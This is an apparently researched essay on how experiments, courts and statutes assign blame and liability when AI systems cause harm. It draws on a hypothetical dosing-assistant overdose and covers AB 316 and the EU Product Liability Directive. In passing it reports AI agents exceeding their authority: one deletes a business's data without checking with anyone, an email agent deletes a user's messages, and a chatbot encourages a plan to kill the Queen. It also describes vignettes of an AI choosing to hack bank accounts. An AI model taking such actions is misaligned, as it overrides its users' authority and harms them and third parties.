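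The first experiment had 260 participants and varied whether the nurse had to authorize each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Whether she had to authorize decisions or could only step in made almost no difference to anyone's rating, so laypeople apparently don't give this distinction the attention that lawyers and regulators do. Whether she had any role made a large difference to her own rating, with a Cohen's d above 1.39. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.39 means that a random person from the higher group gives a higher rating than a random person from the lower group about 84% of the time. The nurse's role also changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board, with d above 0.73.

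The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied the quality of the design. A good design met two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had proposed for meaningful human control. The system had to respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and at least one person had to understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the design violated these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their rating of the nurse hardly changed.

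The effect on ratings of the IT staff and the board was modest, though the abstract calls it pronounced. Design explained about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board, or d of roughly 0.3 and 0.4. People do take a design failure into account, but they give much more weight to the person at the bedside. This suggests that people who learned about the missing recalculation line in the missed overdose case would blame the developer somewhat more, but would blame a pharmacist who had to approve the order almost as much as before.

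### The capacity to prevent a harm

Psychologists often explain such results with the Path Model of Blame, which Bertram Malle and colleagues developed. According to the model, people judge an unintended harm by asking who caused it, who was obliged to prevent it, and who could have prevented it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, who each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. The four included an AI system deleting a business's data and a scammer using a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.

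The mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity, and then divided 100% of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that a party with both the obligation and the capacity to prevent the harm would get at least as much fault as a party with only one of them, and that a party with only one would get at least as much as a party with neither. The prediction held for 84% of the pairs they compared, against 58% when they randomly shuffled each juror's shares. Two parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, not much more than the 27% after shuffling.

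The model therefore predicts who gets more blame much better than it predicts how much. It also doesn't show how much capacity matters by itself, because the ranking treats a party with the means but no duty the same as one with a duty but no means. In the dosing assistant case, the hospital's cleaning contractor may have had physical access to the computer with the settings, but nobody would blame it for leaving out the recalculation line.

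About 36% of the mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system, and this was more common in the two stories where the company deploying the system had also contributed to the harm. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the AI because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only because the deployer's settings allowed it.

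Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. Some of that shift is arithmetic, since removing one party increases everyone else's percentage, but in 27% of the cases the victim or the user gained more than that would explain. One juror had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the same juror lowered the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

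Some people who blame an AI assistant seem to blame the company that deployed it less, even after they learn that the assistant cannot bear blame. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that blaming an AI system does no harm, even though the philosophical argument holds that blaming the assistant need not reduce anyone else's blame.

### Who chose what

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In their stories, somebody's bank accounts get hacked after a user gives an AI system an instruction. British and American participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. In two other versions, the AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking.

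| Who decided what | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Each version had between 52 and 82 participants. When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whichever role the human had. They seem to have treated the obedient AI partly as a tool, but expected a human to refuse. When the party that did the hacking had also thought of it, participants blamed that party more, whether it was human or AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no further difference.

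The dosing assistant falls between these versions. As in the second row, the hospital told it to check doses and let it choose the method, but the assistant failed at the task without choosing to do anything illegal. We can't assume that people blame an AI system for a poor method in the same way as for a criminal one.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer. In one version, the developer's own security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants judged the two developers about equally, although volitionists would see a large difference between ignoring a known danger and failing to look for one. The comparison is confounded because the user was malicious in the first version and only careless in the second.

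Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, particularly the careless one, and left those of the AI largely unchanged. In the version with the ignored tests, participants thought the developer was best able to foresee the outcome, though the developer was far removed from the hack itself. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have meant that the developer could foresee attacks on banks in general, rather than this particular hack. If so, ordinary people agree with the philosophers who think that foreseeing a type of harm is enough.

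### Why the findings seem to conflict

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI system than when it is another person. Across four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank team that had approved loans wrongly, for example by discriminating against some applicants. The human's teammate was either an AI system or another employee, and the story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100.

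The human's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, with effect sizes (d) from 0.24 to 0.71. The difference appeared even when participants imagined being the human. In the one experiment that measured perceived autonomy, the belief that the AI had less freedom to act accounted for a little under half of the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments (publish their hypotheses and analyses in advance), but the result appeared in all four experiments.

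In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* (2025) used stories about driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had violated a norm, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether it was the human or the machine. By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* gave 198 people stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes, and participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. They blamed both less when the situation was complex.

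These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments make different comparisons. Nyilasy's team compared a human who works with an AI to a human who works with a colleague. The driving study compared a machine with a human in the same seat. A person could consistently believe that a bank clerk is more responsible when paired with software, and that software is worse than a human when it makes the same mistake alone. In the first bank experiment, participants assigned slightly more than half the responsibility to an AI teammate and even more to a human one.

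Experiments also differ in how much detail their stories give. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found in an experiment with 2,647 people that participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when details of the accident were missing. The agent's intentions and its effort to prevent the accident also mattered for blame. Readers can base their blame on who broke a rule if the story includes that information, as in the studies by Meier and colleagues. Otherwise they have to guess, and they probably guess differently about a car on the road than about a loan program that follows a bank's rules.

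Blame also depends on how involved the human was. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that people blamed drivers more than users of autonomous cars, and soldiers more than those who left their duties to robot soldiers. As humans became less involved, blame moved to others. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a similar shift among 300 people who read about a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the human's rated responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8.

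The way researchers ask about blame can affect whether it shifts away from a company. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied how seeing a humanlike mind in an AI system affects blame. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who had to divide the blame assigned less of it to the company involved, but those who rated each party separately did not.

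Suppose someone thinks the hospital and the developer each deserve 70 out of 100 points of blame for the missed overdose, and the assistant deserves 40. If we ask about each party separately, the developer gets 70 whether or not the assistant is on the list. If we instead ask the person to divide 100 points in proportion to those ratings, the developer gets 50 without the assistant and about 39 with it, even though the person's opinion of the developer hasn't changed.

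The slider in the bank experiments and the percentages in the mock-juror study force this kind of trade. But the response format can't be the whole explanation, because Carro and Lagnado asked about each party separately, and the user's blame still fell when they added a developer. Some people evidently treat blame as a limited quantity even when nobody asks them to.

### Blaming the forgetful

Experiments on human forgetting separate two reactions that the AI studies mostly mix together. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues told people about Randy, who promises to bake a friend's birthday cake, becomes lost in thought and burns it. They varied whether Randy was generally forgetful or conscientious. They also varied whether he could easily have brought his mind back to the cake that day, or his thoughts were racing and he could not.

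The 240 participants in the first study blamed Randy much more when he could have refocused on the day, giving him about 5.1 points of blame on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 when he couldn't. His character made no reliable difference. A second study, about a man who misses his bus stop, gave the same result.

In the next experiment, with 225 people, Irving and colleagues didn't say whether Randy could have refocused, and instead asked participants to judge this themselves. Participants believed that a forgetful Randy had less control, which lowered their blame by an estimated 0.45 points. Apart from this, his forgetfulness raised blame by 0.63 points, and the net effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a further study with 149 people, the increase was associated with the belief that the lapse reflected the kind of person Randy is "deep down inside".

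The first effect is well established, because Irving and colleagues changed Randy's control directly and blame changed with it. For the second, they only measured participants' beliefs and separated them statistically. If forgetfulness adds 0.63 points after accounting for control, it should also have raised blame in the first two studies, where participants were told how much control Randy had. It added about 0.3 points in the first study, which was not significant, and had no consistent effect in the second. Perhaps participants still assumed that a forgetful Randy had a little less control than they were told.

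The results fit parts of several philosophical theories. Like capacitarians, the participants thought it matters whether a person could have done better. They also reacted to Randy's character, which Moore and Hurd suspect is what we really criticize when we blame someone for negligence. Murray and Krasich (2022) propose that people judge how much control a negligent person had by projecting their own sense of mental control onto that person. If so, a reader who seldom forgets anything may find it obvious that Randy could have remembered the cake.

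Irving and colleagues did not study companies or AI systems, but the two effects they found may explain mixed reactions to unreliable ones. If the dosing assistant misses errors every week, a pharmacist may say that nobody could have expected it to catch a particular overdose, and also that it is a disgrace. The second reaction is better supported for a developer than for Randy, who may be stuck with a poor memory, because a developer with a long record of misses has had time to correct its product.

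### What survey answers can settle

These experiments are good evidence of how people assign blame, but they have limits. The participants were mostly online volunteers from a few rich countries. They read a few sentences about fictional people, and nothing depended on their answers. A real patient's family would know and care much more. Still, people tend to blame someone who had an option and did not use it, whether the case involves cars, surgery, X-rays or investments, so a company can expect the same in other settings.

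The results also help predict which rules will seem fair. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may see rules as arbitrary, and be less willing to follow them, if the rules assign responsibility in ways they find strange. A rule that cleared the nurse completely because the hospital's IT staff had designed the triage system badly would probably meet that resistance. So would a rule that treated a user who could step in very differently from one who had to approve every decision. This is a reason to explain such rules carefully, but not always to give them up, since the public might be wrong about the nurse.

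Surveys can't establish whether a driver deserves blame for a crash. Beckers and colleagues assume that a driver's responsibility should not exceed the driver's ability to avoid the crash, and conclude that the public blames drivers unreasonably. A critic could reject that assumption and defend the public's judgment on the grounds that a driver who agrees to supervise a car takes responsibility for staying alert. Repeating the experiment with 25,000 people would measure public opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't help settle this disagreement. Carro and Lagnado describe their own work as descriptive, not normative.

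Surveys can indirectly affect the moral argument because philosophers often appeal to what most people would say. Hart expected most people to answer "But you should have thought" about the broken vase. If people give such answers partly because they dislike careless characters, the answers are weaker support for the view that a capacity to do better is enough for blame. Someone who blames a hospital because it had an effort menu should ask whether they would still blame it after learning that nobody had time to use the menu. But whether an unusable option is irrelevant to blame is a moral question that survey data cannot settle.

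A vignette experiment on the missed overdose would be easy to run. One group would read that the developer knew about the recalculation line but did not share it. A second would read that the developer printed the line in a guide the hospital never opened, a third that nobody had thought of the line, and a fourth that no instruction would have helped. Each group would rate the blame of the developer, the hospital and the assistant separately. If the third and fourth groups blamed the developer equally, we would know that people do not hold a company responsible just because a fix existed.

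## Law: when courts and statutes accept "we did not control the output" as a defence

A court hearing the injured patient's claim decides who must pay, which is a different question from who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a company must compensate people injured by its defective product even if everyone at the company behaved well. Conversely, a developer that ships a reckless setting and happens to hurt nobody may deserve blame, even though no patient has grounds to sue.

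An AI system cannot be sued, so only the people and companies around it can plead in court that they did not control its output. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement On Liability* reports that the taskforce, which explains how English law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so liability must fall on people or companies. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe American law the same way in *Operational Agency*.

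### Negligence

Negligence is the kind of civil liability closest to blame, because it depends on fault. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of a bill on AI liability, explains that an injured person in the state must prove that the defendant owed and breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused an injury that led to losses such as medical bills. In its example, a company skips recommended safety steps to save money and never properly tests its navigation software on construction zones. A car running the software accelerates at an unmarked road closure and hits a pedestrian. Even if the software "decided" to accelerate, the company is liable because a reasonable company would have tested for closures.

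Lack of control can defeat a negligence claim. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a driver with epilepsy had a seizure, crashed into a shop and injured a woman inside. He had been taking his medication and had gone about 14 years without a seizure. A California appeal court upheld the jury's verdict in his favor, and refused to extend to drivers the strict liability that manufacturers bear for defective products. The developer of the dosing assistant can't rely on this reasoning if its own tests showed 40 misses a month, because it would then be more like a driver who knows he has frequent seizures.

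Developers are more likely to argue that they could not foresee the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that AI systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that foreseeability of this kind can establish a duty of care even if nobody could predict a particular output, but adds that it does not settle how to divide the fault between a developer and a user.

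Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that invented legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk, because they can arise from a calculable tipping point inside a model. They calculate this point for a simplified model with a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier text. A developer cannot use that calculation to predict when a full-sized model will fail, so the developer's own failure rates are better evidence of what the developer could foresee.

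The patient must also show that the breach caused the injury, usually by proving that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The recalculation line had at least a 75% chance of preventing a typical miss, so it meets that standard, though a court may also want evidence about the patient's own order. Damages are usually all or nothing, so a patient can recover in full if a precaution had a 60% chance of preventing the injury, but normally recovers nothing if the chance was 40%.

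### What courts have decided about chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterward, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

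The airline lost because it offered little else in its defense. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. The case is good authority against the claim that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but it does not establish that a company is liable for every wrong answer.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI before trial. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon realized the answer was wrong. The judge also found no evidence of negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce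 such errors and had warned users about them, and Walters did not show what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The judge reasoned that holding OpenAI liable simply for releasing a system it knew could make mistakes would amount to strict liability. Finally, Walters had no damages to claim, since the journalist never published the statement.

When a failure was preventable, the injured patient may have the evidence that Walters lacked. The patient can point to one line of text, its effect on the miss rate and its cost. Warnings would also help the developer less, because the hospital installed the assistant to rely on its checks. But the Walters ruling comes from one trial court and concerns defamation, so judges in an injury case need not follow it.

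Users can also be held responsible for output they did not write. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Restrepo and colleagues point out that the judge imposed sanctions because the lawyers kept vouching for the cases after the court had questioned them. Although the lawyers did not control what ChatGPT wrote, they could choose whether to check it and what to tell the court. A pharmacist who signs off on the assistant's approvals has similar control.

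### Whether a better default is a safer design

Most American claims about unsafe products rest on a defect in manufacture, warnings or design. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts* of 1998, an influential summary that some courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Other courts ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, or allow either test.

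A better default instruction or a higher default effort could arguably count as an alternative design, because the developer chooses both before the product reaches a customer and both affect how safely it works. The alternative is also unusually easy to prove. The patient's experts can run the same model with one more line in its instructions, whereas someone who says that a ladder should have had wider feet may have to build and test one. Under the cost comparison used earlier, the recalculation line is plainly reasonable, and fivefold effort is reasonable at 2 cents an order but not at 50.

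This is an argument from the wording of the test, and not something courts have settled. The developer has several replies:

- **The product may not count as one.** American courts have not agreed on whether software, or what it writes, is a product for this purpose. If it is not, the patient has to prove negligence.
- **The alternative may do harm.** An instruction that catches more overdoses might also stop many correct orders, so a court would have to look at its effect on all of them.
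- **The hospital could have chosen the safer setting.** In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving off an optional safety device if the buyer knows the product well and knows that the device is available, the product can be reasonably safe without it in some uses, and the buyer is able to weigh the risks.

The New York rule would protect a developer that told the hospital how many errors each effort level misses. It would not protect one that offered settings marked "low", "medium" and "high" without figures, because the hospital could not weigh risks it had no way of knowing. A court applying this rule would therefore require more than an available option to excuse the developer, whereas participants in the experiments on manual mode blamed car owners more just because an option existed.

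Hindsight matters less in court than in public debate. The design test concerns what was reasonable when the company sold the product. Under the federal rules of evidence, a patient cannot use a fix made after the injury to prove that the product was defective, but can use it to show that the fix was feasible if the developer denies that. So if the developer added the recalculation line the day after the overdose, the patient would need other evidence, such as an earlier test report, that the line should have been there already.

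*Garcia v. Character Technologies* might have clarified how the design test applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Restrepo and colleagues mention a similar early ruling in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court let claims about an algorithm's design proceed.

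### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has banned one version of this defence by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), approved in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect at the start of 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant can still present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of another person or entity.

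The statute may or may not bar the defence "we did not control the output", depending on what the developer means. It rules out the argument that the assistant approved the overdose on its own initiative, but a developer can still argue that no sensible testing would have revealed this type of failure, because that argument concerns foreseeability. A judge would have to find out which argument the developer meant, and some defendants will probably try to present the first as the second.

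According to the California Legislature's analysis, TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would lead to strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text addresses most of this objection well, because it expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability and other people's fault, and the injured person still has to prove negligence or a defect.

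The ban may change the outcome of few cases. According to the same analysis, no court had yet tested the autonomy defense, and companies had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or a federal law that protects online platforms. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the statute makes explicit what courts would probably have concluded anyway. The ban's main benefit may be to save injured people years of litigation over a weak argument.

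The statute also affects how a jury divides fault. An AI system is presumably not a "person or entity", so a jury could not do what one mock juror did and give the assistant 15% of the fault. The jury could give a share to the hospital. In California, a negligent developer might then have to pay all the patient's medical bills and lost earnings but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering.

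### The European directive: control as the power to update

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, extends strict liability to software. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so is relevant to whether it is defective. The directive's recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A dosing assistant seems to belong in the same category, so its missed overdose would be evidence of a defect, but not conclusive evidence, because people may not be entitled to expect an assistant that never misses anything.

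Under the directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control if, for example, the manufacturer can supply software updates. Control therefore means the power to change the product, not to determine what it does on a given occasion. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps this control for as long as it can alter the model or its default instructions.

This definition weakens a traditional defense. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The European Union's directive denies them this defense if the defect comes from software within their control, or from a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety. If the assistant was safe at launch and the developer then made it defective by lowering the default effort, the developer could not use this defense. According to the recitals,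 however, the directive imposes no duty to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable if the product's owner failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible to anyone, not just to the company, could not have revealed the defect. This must hold for as long as the product remained within the manufacturer's control, which means the manufacturer can lose the defense as research progresses. The defense concerns the defect rather than the individual output, so a developer can't use it merely because nobody could predict which order the assistant would miss, if reasonable tests would have revealed the pattern. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove this defense, subject to conditions.

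Lack of control over an output is not among the defenses listed in the directive. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better version exists or appears later. So the fact that the developer later added the recalculation line would not by itself prove a defect, but evidence that the developer already had the line and left it out would make the patient's case much stronger.

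| The developer's plea | Negligence claim in California | Claim under the European directive |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI acted on its own" | Barred by AB 316 | Not a listed defense |
| "Nobody could have foreseen this type of failure" | Can defeat the claim | Works only if the best available knowledge could not have revealed the defect |
| "We warned that it makes mistakes" | Can be evidence of reasonable care | Cannot make a defective product safe |
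| "The hospital left out the line" | Can reduce the developer's share | Does not reduce what the patient can recover from the developer |

The hospital may sometimes count as a manufacturer. The directive covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that built its own assistant could be liable without fault. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Writing ordinary instructions for a dosing product is probably not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer expects customers to do it. Turning a general chatbot into a dosing checker might be, if that increased the risk and changed the chatbot's purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen.

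The directive could also help with the problem that companies hold most of the evidence about their failures. Once a patient has made a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Under the recitals, the patient does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

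Many AI failures fall outside the directive, which covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It would not have covered the cost of Moffatt's ticket, and probably would not have covered the business database that Replit's agent deleted. The recitals also exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and courts will have to decide how this applies when a chatbot harms someone through what it tells them.

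The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and older products generally stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other states had published drafts. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft. A directive does not usually bind private companies until a state writes it into national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the older rules. Courts should interpret those rules in line with the new ones where they can.

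### Proposals for reform

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which leaves such claims to national law.

Great Britain, which the new directive does not cover, may adopt similar rules. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) describes provisional proposals that the Law Commission, an official law-reform body, published in October 2026. They would treat AI systems as products and keep the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Where the evidence poses exceptional difficulty, a company would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. According to Legal 500's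 *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and none of the proposals is law yet.

The taskforce on English law thinks that judges can adapt existing rules. Its final statement, as summarized in Mondaq's *AI Liability*, recognizes that AI systems are unpredictable and that users have limited control over their outputs, but concludes that these difficulties are no greater than those of earlier technologies. The taskforce suggests that developers might be liable for creating a "source of danger", and that supplying software updates could support a finding that an application developer had taken on a duty of care. One drawback of the second suggestion is that a developer might avoid the duty by not updating its product.

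Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for systems that plan and act over many steps. It would define a developer's duty of care by four features: checks on the limits of the system's task, openness about what the system does and does not know, confirmation with the user during the task, and logs that investigators can use. Courts would read the logs to find where the system departed from what the user had authorized. Yao compares a departure made without checking with the user to an employee pursuing personal business, for which an employer is usually not liable, and also turns to strict product liability. This approach would excuse some users for lack of control, but not the developer.

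The standard fits the email agent that lost its user's instruction and deleted her messages, since a check on its limits should have stopped it. It fits the missed overdose less well, because the assistant gave one wrong answer to one order and its log would contain no departure. A developer could also provide all four features and still ship a default effort setting at which the assistant misses too many errors. Yao leaves simple tools to the ordinary rules on defects and warnings, so the question about default settings would remain.

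Mukherjee and Chang would instead use a system's behavior as evidence about the people who made it. They propose that courts let the system's pursuit of goals stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. Courts could then trace fault through the system to developers, deployers and users without making AI a legal person.

Safety features are reasonable evidence of a developer's care, because people chose them. A model's written reasoning and its behaviour are more doubtful evidence. If an AI assistant noted in its reasoning that a dose looked high and approved the order anyway, that would not show that anyone at the developer foresaw the error. The same model can also behave very differently under a hospital's instructions than under the developer's, and a careful developer's model will sometimes fail by chance. Test reports, default settings and internal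 messages are more direct evidence of what the developer knew, and courts can already order companies to produce them.

### Where the law departs from the philosophers

In negligence cases, courts usually ignore the personal limits that matter to most theories of blame. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man's badly built haystack caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the English court held that he had to take the care a prudent person would take. A capacitarian would ask whether he was capable of better judgment, and a volitionist whether he knew he was doing wrong. Courts can likewise hold a small, inexperienced developer to the standard of a competent one, even if its staff did their best.

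The European directive goes further by counting a manufacturer's power to improve its product as control, even if the manufacturer never uses that power. This resembles the capacitarian view, but capacitarians also require a fair opportunity. The directive's nearest equivalent is the scientific-knowledge defense, which depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer had a fair chance to learn.

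Civil law also gives luck a role that the Control Principle would not allow. If two firms are equally careless but only one firm's assistant injures a patient, only that firm pays compensation. This is easier to defend for compensation than for blame, because the patient needs the money and it is reasonable for the firm that caused the injury to provide it. Like someone who breaks a vase while fainting, a company can owe money without having done anything wrong.

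Criminal law is closest to the volitionist view, since serious crimes usually require intent or some other guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a chatbot had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Krook thinks that a person who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The chatbot could not be guilty, because it has no legal personality and the law does not recognize it as having a mind. It would be hard to convict the developer without evidence that someone there meant to help.

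Krook calls this a responsibility gap and suggests filling part of it with strict-liability offenses for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risk. But a conviction condemns the offender, so convicting a developer that took every reasonable precaution would be much harder to justify than ordering it to compensate a victim. An offense of releasing a system without required tests would avoid this problem, because the developer controls whether it runs them.
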